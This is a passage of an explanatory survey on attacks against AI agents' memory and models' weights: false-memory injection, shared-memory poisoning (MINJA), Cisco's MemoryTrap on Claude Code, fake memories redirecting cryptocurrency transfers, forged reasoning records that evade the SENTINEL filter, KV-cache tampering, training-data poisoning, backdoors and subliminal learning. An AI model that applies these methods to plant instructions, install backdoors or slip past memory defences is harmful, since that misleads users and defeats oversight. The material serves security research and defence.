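To study the later steps, the researchers placed false memories among harmless ones and started new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were on a topic related to the false memory, and for these, a model acting as memory manager retrieved the false entry in 90% to 98% of cases. Once retrieved, it influenced 42% to 85% of the conversations, depending on the model. In tests with agents in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, the agent carried out or attempted the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of cases.

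When requests were unrelated to the entry, the memory manager retrieved it in at most 18% of cases, and the models rarely used it. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never used it in conversation. The highest rate of use was 17%, for Gemini acting as an agent.

Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the difference to "contextual assimilation". A false memory on the right topic looks like useful background, so the model can follow it while still doing what the user asked. If the memory store contains a false entry that the user has diabetes, a model asked for a meal plan may treat this as a requirement. An agent asked to export a file may also send a copy to an outside address because of a false memory that the user always wants this. Server administration was the most vulnerable field, where agents followed the false memory in 27 of 30 cases, compared with 5 of 54 in managing social media accounts.

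The protection provided by the retrieval step depends on the retrieval method. Some systems use a similarity search that always returns a fixed number of entries, however poor the match. When the researchers tested a search that returned the five closest of 40 to 60 memories, it returned the false action memories for 98% or 99% of the *unrelated* requests. The researchers attribute this to the general resemblance between requests to an agent and notes about how to carry out tasks. If a system puts every saved memory into the context, retrieval provides no protection, and safety depends on the model's ability to recognise that an entry is irrelevant or harmful.

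The researchers also calculated success rates for the whole chain. With a memory manager handling retrieval, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. For unrelated requests, the highest rates were 1% in conversations and 5% in agent tasks. The 3% is probably Claude's rate, since multiplying its three separate rates gives about 4%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because for GPT-5.4 it gives 79% for agent tasks, which is above the reported maximum of 66%.

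A false memory is therefore most dangerous when the attacker can guess what the user will ask about, which is often easy. For example, someone who poisons a page on accounting software can expect its readers to ask their assistants about accounting.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well in the main tests and badly on the live product

The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites of four assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes replied that it could not form memories even though the feature was on, and sometimes reported saving one that the researchers could not find.

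Claude's result on the website does not contradict the main tests, in which it resisted more attacks than any other model, because the researchers used only attacks that had already succeeded against the same model in the laboratory. They wanted to know whether their simulation was realistic, and for Claude it largely was. Nobody tried the many attacks that Claude had resisted, so the 24 successes do not mean that the live product saves 96% of all such false memories. The manual tests also stopped once the memory was saved, so they do not show how often Claude would later have used it.

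That leaves the question of why Claude did better in the main tests. Part of the answer lies in the software around the model. Each provider has its own system prompt, its own memory tool and its own way of presenting documents and memories to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues swapped these setups among three models and ran 100 cases with each combination:

| Model | OpenAI-style setup | Anthropic-style setup | Google-style setup |
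|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

Claude saved more than twice as many false memories in the OpenAI-style setup as in its own, while GPT-5.5 saved hardly any in the Anthropic-style and Google-style setups. The setup clearly matters a great deal, but those two may not make a model more careful, since a model may also save less because it is not used to another company's memory tool. The setups were also reconstructions, some based on leaked prompts or on guesses from how the products behave.

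How often false memories are saved also depends on the model. Even in the OpenAI-style setup, Claude saved only 56% of the false memories meant to cause actions, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that Claude's lower rate may come from its safety training.

Once a false memory was in place, Claude also openly refused to follow it more often than the other models did. As an agent, it left the false memory unused in 134 of 200 cases and openly refused in 49 of those. The other models openly refused between 1 and 12 times, and silently ignored the memory in the other cases where they didn't use it. An open refusal can alert the user to the problem. If the agent silently ignores the false memory, the entry stays in the memory store, and the agent may act on it when a later request fits it better.

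### Poisoning a shared memory by asking questions

Some agents keep one memory for many users, so an ordinary user can affect what the agent tells others. Dong and colleagues presented an attack of this kind, MINJA (Memory Injection Attack), at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. The attacker only sends questions to the agent and needs no special access or poisoned document.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could plant a false memory in an agent that hospital staff share to look up health records. The agent stores past questions with its solutions and retrieves similar ones as examples for new questions. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a false explanation of why the agent should look under patient B. The agent does so and stores the exchange. The attacker then repeats the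 question with shorter and shorter versions of the explanation, until the stored record is brief and looks plausible. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent may follow that example and return patient B's data.

Dong and colleagues claimed that over 95% of their attempts got the malicious record into memory, and that on most datasets over 70% led to the wrong result. Sunil and colleagues suspected that these figures depended on favourable conditions, particularly a memory that started almost empty. In January 2026 they reported tests with one pair of patients, 50 versions of the attack and two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

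With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama. When the memory already held six legitimate records, two of them about patient A, success fell to under 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. The agent retrieved only the three records most similar to the question, and the legitimate ones displaced the malicious ones or gave the model better examples to follow. Doubling the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference, but retrieving ten records instead of three raised the success rate to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama.

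Their reported injection rates are harder to interpret. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell from 100% to about 27% when legitimate records were present, which the researchers attribute to the agent no longer selecting the malicious ones. The rate therefore partly measures retrieval and isn't directly comparable with the 95% in the original claim.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital, where the memory might contain millions of records. Their experiment shows that the attack looks more effective when the memory is almost empty, but it doesn't quite support their conclusion. The protection came from legitimate records similar to the doctor's question, so millions of records about other patients might not help much if nobody has yet asked about patient A.

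The agent in the study also compared records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into another. A search by meaning might behave differently. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, such a search ranked the false entry among the top five of 40 to 60 memories for at least 90% of related requests. The attackers had worded that entry to match likely questions, while the harmless memories came from a separate dataset and had not been chosen to compete with it. Legitimate memories probably protect an agent much more when they cover the same topics as the false one.

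### Giving each memory a trust score

Sunil and colleagues also tested a defence that gives every candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The score depends on a model's assessment of whether the agent's code is safe and relevant, on whether its answer is correct, and on a search for suspicious patterns. Only entries that score above a threshold go into memory. Their scores then decline with age, and the agent stops retrieving entries that fall below the threshold.

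The defence was tested against 101 malicious questions, first with GPT-4o-mini and then with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 entries that came up for storage, which kept malicious entries out but left the memory empty and therefore useless. With Gemini, it accepted 82 of 151 entries and gave each a perfect score of 1.0, but on inspection 54 of the 82 were malicious.

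Raising the threshold would not have helped in the second run, because the malicious entries already had the highest possible score. The retrieval filter would also have let them all through. The researchers conclude that the defence measured the model's confidence, which a well-worded attack can raise. In each run the same model served as both the agent and its guard, so whatever misled one was likely to mislead the other.

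The defence could even compare the agent's answers with the correct ones from the dataset, which a hospital couldn't do because it uses such an agent to get answers it doesn't have yet. For future work, the researchers suggest checking claims against an independent source. For example, a defence could check a claim that patient A's records have moved to patient B against the hospital's own database.

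### Use by criminals

Most of what is known about planting false memories comes from security researchers. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) that attackers do not yet use the technique widely and that researchers have done most of the demonstrations. This is one expert's assessment, not a systematic count.

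The clearest evidence of use outside research is Microsoft's report of companies that tried to get assistants to remember them as trusted sources. Dash and colleagues also list Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, among the systems affected by real-world incidents, but in both cases security researchers were demonstrating a weakness.

Cisco's researchers found an attack, which they named MemoryTrap, that could compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming agent. Idan Habler of Cisco told Help Net Security (*Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, 2026) that the attack reached both the agent's lasting memory and other instructions it trusts. The weakness has since been fixed. Habler warns that where agents share context, one poisoned entry can spread to other users' sessions or to subagents, the helper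 agents that a main agent assigns tasks to.

The lack of known criminal cases is only weak evidence that there have been none. A false memory may take effect weeks after the agent read the page it came from, and the memory entry often doesn't record its source. Someone whose assistant recommends a fraudulent supplier may report the fraud without learning that a web page planted the recommendation.

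## Altering stored memories and reasoning records directly

An attacker who can write directly to an agent's memory store can plant an entry without getting the model to save it. The attack can then fail only if the agent doesn't retrieve the entry or doesn't use it. The attacker also chooses the entry's exact wording and any labels the system keeps for its date, source or reliability. Write access can also let the attacker delete true entries.

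Some defences do not cover attackers who alter stored memories directly. *MemLineage* (2026), for example, proposes a way to protect agent memory but assumes that attackers cannot insert raw entries with labels they have chosen.

### How an attacker gets write access

Sometimes the store is a database that somebody left open. Chroma is an open-source database that chatbots search for text relevant to a user's question, and agents can also keep memories in it. It doesn't require a login unless the person setting it up turns that on. The security company UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 Chroma databases reachable from the internet in April 2025, and 406 of them returned data to anonymous visitors. In a demonstration, UpGuard's researchers added misleading documents, removed correct ones and replaced others with text that sent users to an attacker's site. Most of the 406 contained only experiments,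 so the number of working chatbots at risk was much smaller.

A login requirement doesn't protect a server if a flaw in its software lets attackers bypass the login. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* describes a flaw, found by the security company HiddenLayer, that let outsiders run their own code on a Chroma server without logging in.

An attacker can also alter memories through a tool, agent or program that already has access to them. *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools that insert or delete records in an agent's memory database, or delete the local files where the agent keeps its memories. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that when several agents share a memory store, one compromised agent can write hostile entries for the others to read. If the memory is a plain text file on the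 user's computer, any program running under the user's account can usually edit it.

### MemoryTrap

Cisco's MemoryTrap attack on Claude Code used MEMORY.md files, where Claude Code keeps notes on the user's preferences and projects. In the version Cisco tested, the harness loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, so the model treated them as instructions with high authority.

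The attack begins with a code repository that depends on a malicious package. The user asks Claude Code to set up the repository, the agent offers to install the missing packages, and the user approves. The installer, npm, lets a package run its own script during installation. In Cisco's demonstration, this script overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine. It also changed the global settings so that a command ran before each of the user's prompts and added its output to the context. The script then edited the user's command-line configuration so that automatic memory was on whenever Claude Code started, even if the user had turned it off.

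The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the model complied every time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. The model recommended putting it directly in a source file that would be saved with the rest of the project's code, and gave no warning.

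Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. One of the Cisco researchers calls this "the right fix for the path we found" in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks. The fix gives the memories less authority, but Cisco doesn't describe any change that would stop a script from rewriting them.

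Anthropic told Cisco that Claude Code fully trusts the user's account on the machine. Scripts running under that account may change settings and memories by design, and users are responsible for checking what they install. Such changes are still tampering, because a user who approves an installation has not knowingly agreed to new instructions in all their other projects. The altered notes also remain after the user deletes the repository and the package. Anthropic's position has some merit, though, since a malicious script with the user's permissions can do plenty of harm without touching the agent.

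### Fake memories in cryptocurrency agents

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) found that ElizaOS kept its entire conversation history, across all users and platforms, in one database. It regularly added parts of this history to the context when deciding what to do.

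The researchers began with ordinary prompt injection. They posted a reply on X asking for a transfer, and the agent sent them 0.001 ether on a test network, where the coins have no value. When they repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network, the agent sent them real money. They could stop this attack by marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

Next they sent the agent a Discord message that contained a made-up conversation history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but its harness, ElizaOS, automatically saved the whole message, as it did with every message. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker's wallet. In another test, the researchers edited an agent's database directly, adding an instruction to redirect all future transfers. The agent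 then redirected a transfer on a test network, although the request contained no hostile text.

To measure the effect, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks. They put the same core text either in a tool's output or in what looked like a summary of the agent's past work. One system prompt had no special warnings, and another told the agent to get the user's confirmation before any transaction. The table shows the share of attacks in the trading tasks that achieved the attacker's goal.

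| Model | Tool output, default prompt | Memory, default prompt | Tool output, confirmation prompt | Memory, confirmation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.5% | 94.6% | 11.3% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 96.2% | 4.1% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75.1% | 78.7% | 10.8% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.8% | 73.9% | 0.2% | 35.9% |

The attack did better through memory in 35 of 36 comparisons, counting the other kinds of task and a third system prompt. The difference was most striking in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which almost never followed the text in a tool's output but usually followed it when it was in memory.

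These rates cover only the last step of an attack, because the researchers put the false memory directly into the prompt. A sample log in the paper also shows the memory reaching the model in a message with the user's role tag, which normally carries more authority than a tool's output, so some of the gap may come from the tag and not from any special trust in memories. The models are also several generations old.

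With the confirmation prompt, GPT-4o completed only 11 of 78 trading tasks when there was no attack, compared with 68 under the default prompt, presumably because nobody was there to confirm anything. Fine-tuning worked better. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples that included false memories, and the attack's success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7% without making the model less useful. They tested this only on simple, single-step tasks.

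### Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

Some agents store their past decisions and the reasons for them to avoid repeating the work. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged such records. For their attack, FARMA, they assume that the attacker can write to the store but cannot read it, change the model or see what the agent does.

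One test agent imports patient data into a hospital database and is supposed to check it first. The forged entries record that these checks are already complete for data from a certain source. They don't tell the agent to skip anything, so a filter that looks for words like "skip" or "bypass" finds nothing. The attacker writes three of these entries, labels them as verified and as the agent's own work, then adds ten more, each citing the earlier ones as a growing track record.

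The repetition makes the agent more likely to retrieve a forged entry. It also defeats A-MemGuard, a defence that flags memories which disagree with the majority, because the forged entries become the majority.

An agent has good reason to check a claim on a web page, but it saves its own reasoning so that it won't have to check again. Karamchandani and colleagues found that the hospital agent retrieved reasoning records in 98% of ordinary tasks and used them 63.3% of the time. They did not test the same claims presented as an outsider's, so their experiment doesn't show how much difference the agent's apparent authorship makes. The closest evidence is Patlan and colleagues' comparison of memory with tool output, which has the problem with role tags.

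The researchers ran each task once with an empty memory and once with the forged entries. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent was careful with the empty memory and did what the attacker wanted with the forged entries. Each rate below is based on 50 planned trials.

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard, simpler version | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital data import (three models) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
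| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Online shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

The hospital agent had to make a yes-or-no decision, and nothing in its prompt contradicted the forged record. The other two agents could see search results or product listings, which gave them competing evidence. The 100% figure therefore applies to an agent that decides largely from its memory. The results also don't show what happens as the number of genuine records grows. In Sunil and colleagues' tests of a different attack on a hospital agent, a few relevant genuine records made a great difference.

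SENTINEL is the researchers' own defence. It screens entries with four simple filters and then a fifth layer, the Reasoning Guard, which did all the work against FARMA: without it the attack succeeded every time, and on its own it stopped every attempt on the hospital agent. The guard looks for five signs of forgery:

- an entry from an outside source that is written like the agent's own reasoning
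- a claim to more previous runs than the store contains
- many stock phrases typical of forged logs
- a perfect record over an implausibly large number of runs
- an opening typical of the forged entries

Each sign gets a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the guard adds them up with equal weights:

F = 0.2 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅)

The guard rejects an entry if F is above 0.5, which requires at least three signs. The researchers' example of an initial forged entry shows exactly three. If an attacker reworded it to avoid one of them, F would be at most 0.4 and the guard would accept the entry.

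SENTINEL wrongly rejected none of 326 genuine records, but the researchers had built its list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's templates. When they paraphrased the attack's entries to avoid the known patterns, SENTINEL gave no significant protection. It may catch a careless forger, but the 0% result is little evidence that it would stop one who has read the paper.

### How one altered record spreads

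Suppose a company's employees share an assistant with a single memory store. One entry gives a paper supplier's bank account number, which ends in 4471. An attacker with a stolen database password replaces it with his own account number, which ends in 9026.

On Monday, Priya asks the assistant to pay the supplier. It retrieves the entry, pays the attacker and saves a note that it paid account 9026 without errors. On Tuesday, Tom asks for a list of suppliers. The assistant gives a subagent the job and the relevant memories, and the subagent saves a spreadsheet containing account 9026. On Wednesday, an administrator notices the altered entry and corrects it. On Thursday, Li asks the assistant to pay the supplier "the same way as last time". It finds Monday's note and pays the attacker again.

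The attacker changed one record, and the assistant and its subagent made the other two copies. Monday's note is also more convincing than the original entry, because it is the agent's own record of a payment that went through. Idan Habler of Cisco calls this kind of mixing "trust laundering" in his interview with Help Net Security. An agent that reads another agent's memory takes in any false content it holds, without the history that would show its source.

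Sharing also gives a false record more chances to be used. If each of 100 sessions independently has a 5% chance of retrieving and following it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of a shared store can affect one another even without an attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a store that mixed 763 past logins from different users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the agent retrieved somebody else's login, but it rarely used it. In a harder test, the store had no login for the current user and presented another person's as theirs. Seven agents used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs. Adding the owner's name reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. This is encouraging for ordinary mix-ups, but somebody who can edit the store can also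 change the name.

Giving each assistant a separate memory doesn't fully prevent an attack from spreading, because people exchange documents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people whose assistants had private memories and no direct contact. An assistant that read a poisoned report saved instructions from it and later put them into new documents, which other people's assistants read. In the larger simulations, with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants and passed through as many as eight in a row.

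Assistants tend to shorten or reword what they save, which damages the attack text each time they pass it on. The attacker therefore used the saved instructions to make each assistant send its new documents through the attacker's web service, which inserted a fresh copy of the text. This version of the attack would fail against an assistant that cannot send files to unknown services.

### The model's working cache

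A model also has a short-term working store that is not text. For each token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key *k* and a value *v*. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token's query, *q*, with the stored keys and takes a weighted sum of the values:

output = Σ *a*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is proportional to exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of each key, and the weights *a*ᵢ add up to 1. The server keeps the keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Changing an earlier token's key alters how much weight that token gets, and changing its value alters what it contributes. The visible conversation stays the same, so someone reading the log wouldn't see the tampering.

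Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, replaced part of a model's cache during a response with cache data computed from text on another topic. They tested 324 configurations on Qwen 3 models and found that an attacker could steer the output this way without changing the prompt. *Can Transformer Memory Be Corrupted?* (2025) reports that disturbing the cache of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Gemma models made their confidence less reliable and caused failures in tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and that simple defences helped only partly.

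Overwriting a cache directly requires access to the running system, and an attacker with that much access often has easier options. Two later attacks exploit how servers manage caches for many users. Some servers save time by reusing the cache for a passage when it appears again, even in a different place. But the cached numbers also depend on the text that came before the passage. In *HijackKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker submits a common, harmless passage after text of his own. If the server reuses that cache for another user, the attacker's text can influence the answer without appearing in the user's prompt.

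*BlockJack* (2026) instead uses a fault attack on the table that records which parts of the cache belong to which request. Changing an entry can make one user's request read numbers computed from the attacker's text.

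## Changing a model's learned weights

An outsider can change a model's weights by influencing the data a developer trains it on, or by altering the file that stores the weights after training. Either change can affect everyone who uses that copy of the model.

### How training data becomes weights

Training starts from weights that are essentially random. The training program gives the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes a loss, *L*, which is high if the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. It changes each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

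new *w* = *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss rises as *w* rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In pretraining, the program repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens, mostly text from the web. In post-training, the developer continues training the model on smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples, which teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

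This procedure treats every passage the same way, whoever wrote it. If a few hundred web pages call a certain car maker the safest, each one adjusts the weights so that the model is slightly more likely to finish such sentences with that maker's name. Anyone who controls some of the training data can therefore change the weights indirectly, by choosing text from which the training program calculates the changes.

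### A toy backdoor

Suppose a shop fine-tunes a model to decide on refunds, using examples from a contractor. A dishonest employee of the contractor adds several hundred examples in which the customer's message contains "blue heron" and the assistant approves the refund regardless of the circumstances. In the other examples, the assistant follows the shop's policy. The model can fit both sets by learning the policy with one exception. "Blue heron" is now the trigger of a backdoor, and approving the refund is the response. A tester who doesn't know the phrase would find nothing wrong.

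The honest examples help hide the backdoor because they train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make an agent call a tool covertly, reports on 161 training runs with different mixtures of data. When the data contained at least as many honest examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor showed the backdoor behavior on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

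### The 250-document result

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) challenged this assumption in October 2025. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor would make a model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

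The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is high when a text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 means noticeably worse text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

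The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. The standard amount of training text in the study was about 20 tokens per weight, which gives these shares:

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned examples.

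These results are good evidence that adding clean data doesn't reliably protect a model, but much weaker evidence that 250 documents could plant a *dangerous* backdoor. Writing gibberish is simple to learn, and it mostly lets an attacker make a model useless on certain pages. The team also tested the models straight after pretraining, so the study doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

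The exact number of poisoned documents may matter less to attackers than the harder task of getting any particular page into the training data. In its own account of the study, Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer.

### Getting text into the training data

Some datasets are easy to tamper with. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million captioned images. The dataset lists web addresses instead of containing the images, so an attacker can buy expired addresses and change what later users download.

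For ordinary web text, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied public comment sections. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that many developers use, and simulated adding comments to them without posting anything online. An attack has to get through three stages:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

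At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the training data. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do this. They ruled out advertisements because their content doesn't appear in the text the crawling software extracts.

However, the 250-document threshold may not apply to comments. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would total fewer than 10,000 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the earlier study. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims.

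Planting opinions may therefore be more practical than planting gibberish. The team trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, which shifted their preferences. Post-training then removed much of the effect, especially in the larger models. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of it, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

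Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned documents looked like technical notes and stated a false rule that a certain trigger calls for downloading and running a script from a particular address. An attacker who controls the address can change the script, and therefore the backdoor's effect, at any time without further access to the model.

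One trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could occur naturally on that company's machines. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

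Stating the rule in prose worked much better than showing the agent obeying it in sample conversations, which achieved only 3.2% with the file path. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a habit of responding a certain way but leaves in place a false belief about what a situation requires.

This attack used about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The file path was about nine times as effective as the rare string with 500,000 documents, but the team did not test it with so few as 2,500, so the number needed for a practical attack remains unknown. In the fine-tuning experiments of *SilentCall*, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even where 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than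 their share of the data, but there's no reason to treat 250 as the number needed for every backdoor.

The evidence on model size is also mixed. Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with size, from 13.1% in a model with 600 million weights to 92.7% in a larger one. The opinions Graf and colleagues planted survived less well in larger models. The two teams planted different things and used different post-training, so neither trend is a safe guide to models hundreds of times larger.

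### Subliminal learning

Training data can also change a model in a way that no one reading the data would notice. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filter out any answer that contains anything else. They then train a "student", a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before training.

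Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers, called activations. The prompt about cats moves the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the model is writing. If *h* is the activation and *x* is a request, the average shift is:

*v* = E[ *h*(cat prompt, *x*) − *h*(neutral prompt, *x*) ]

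The shift slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks. The student starts with the same weights, so it can imitate those picks by learning a similar shift, which also changes what it says about animals. When the researchers removed *v* from the teacher while it wrote the lists, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

Subliminal learning often fails, and researchers have found several conditions under which it does:

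- **The teacher and student come from different base models.** Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a Qwen model to count letters and then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student based on the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 59.8%, but one based on Nemotron, a different model, scored 9.5%, about the same as without the training.
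- **The model represents the trait only weakly.** For four animals, Blank and colleagues found that adding *v* directly to a model had no effect on its preferences. None of the four preferences passed to a student.
- **Someone has altered the data.** According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.
- **The system prompt differs from the one in training.** In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the original system prompt and in 12.9% without it.
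- **The developer trains all the weights.** Most experiments instead train a small add-on to the model and leave its original weights alone. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained everything, and that it also depended on the size of the add-on.

The last condition is in dispute. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is usually absent when all the weights can change freely. But they brought it back by penalizing weights for moving far from their starting values, as developers often do to prevent overfitting. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a stronger version, in which the researchers add a shift directly to the teacher's activations, and reports that it works without a small add-on.

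To use subliminal learning for tampering, an attacker would have to know which base model the victim uses and get the victim to train on data from a teacher built on the same base model. Both are feasible with open models, whose weights anyone can download, but the student may not learn exactly the trait the attacker intended. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had.

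Even a backdoor can pass from teacher to student this way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on about 90,000 of its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never when the name was male. These students also had access to the teacher's probabilities for each token, which a published dataset would not normally include. When students had only the numbers, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists, and the final rate was 8.5%.

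A developer can also pass on a trait this way by accident. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight more kinds of training task and proposes a method for detecting and preventing it.

### Editing one stored fact

Someone who has the file of weights can change it directly. Although nobody can look up a fact in the file, it is possible to find a layer of the model that helps to produce the fact and alter that layer. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of weights. Let *k* be the input to one such matrix, *W*, when the model reads about a company's head office, and suppose that the output *Wk* leads it to name the right city. The attacker finds a different output, *u*, which leads to the wrong city, and adds this to the matrix:

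Δ*W* = (*u* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

The new matrix turns *k* into exactly *u*. For any other input *j*, the output changes by (*u* − *Wk*) multiplied by (*k*·*j*)/(*k*·*k*). If *j* has nothing in common with *k*, that fraction is zero and the output for *j* stays the same. If the fraction is 0.6, the output for *j* changes 60% as much as the output for *k*, so the model may also become wrong about similar companies. ROME, a 2022 research method, refines this calculation to protect other facts.

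An edit like this requires far less computing than training, and the attacker can test the result before releasing it. But it changes only the attacker's own copy, so the attacker has to get other people to use that copy or break into the developer's storage to reach the original.

### Malicious add-ons

It can be easier to distribute an add-on than a whole model. The most common kind uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original matrix *W*₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

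*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*) *BA*

The rank *r* is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α controls the strength of the add-on. If *W*₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an add-on of rank 8 contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. People share add-ons as small files that give a model a certain skill or style.

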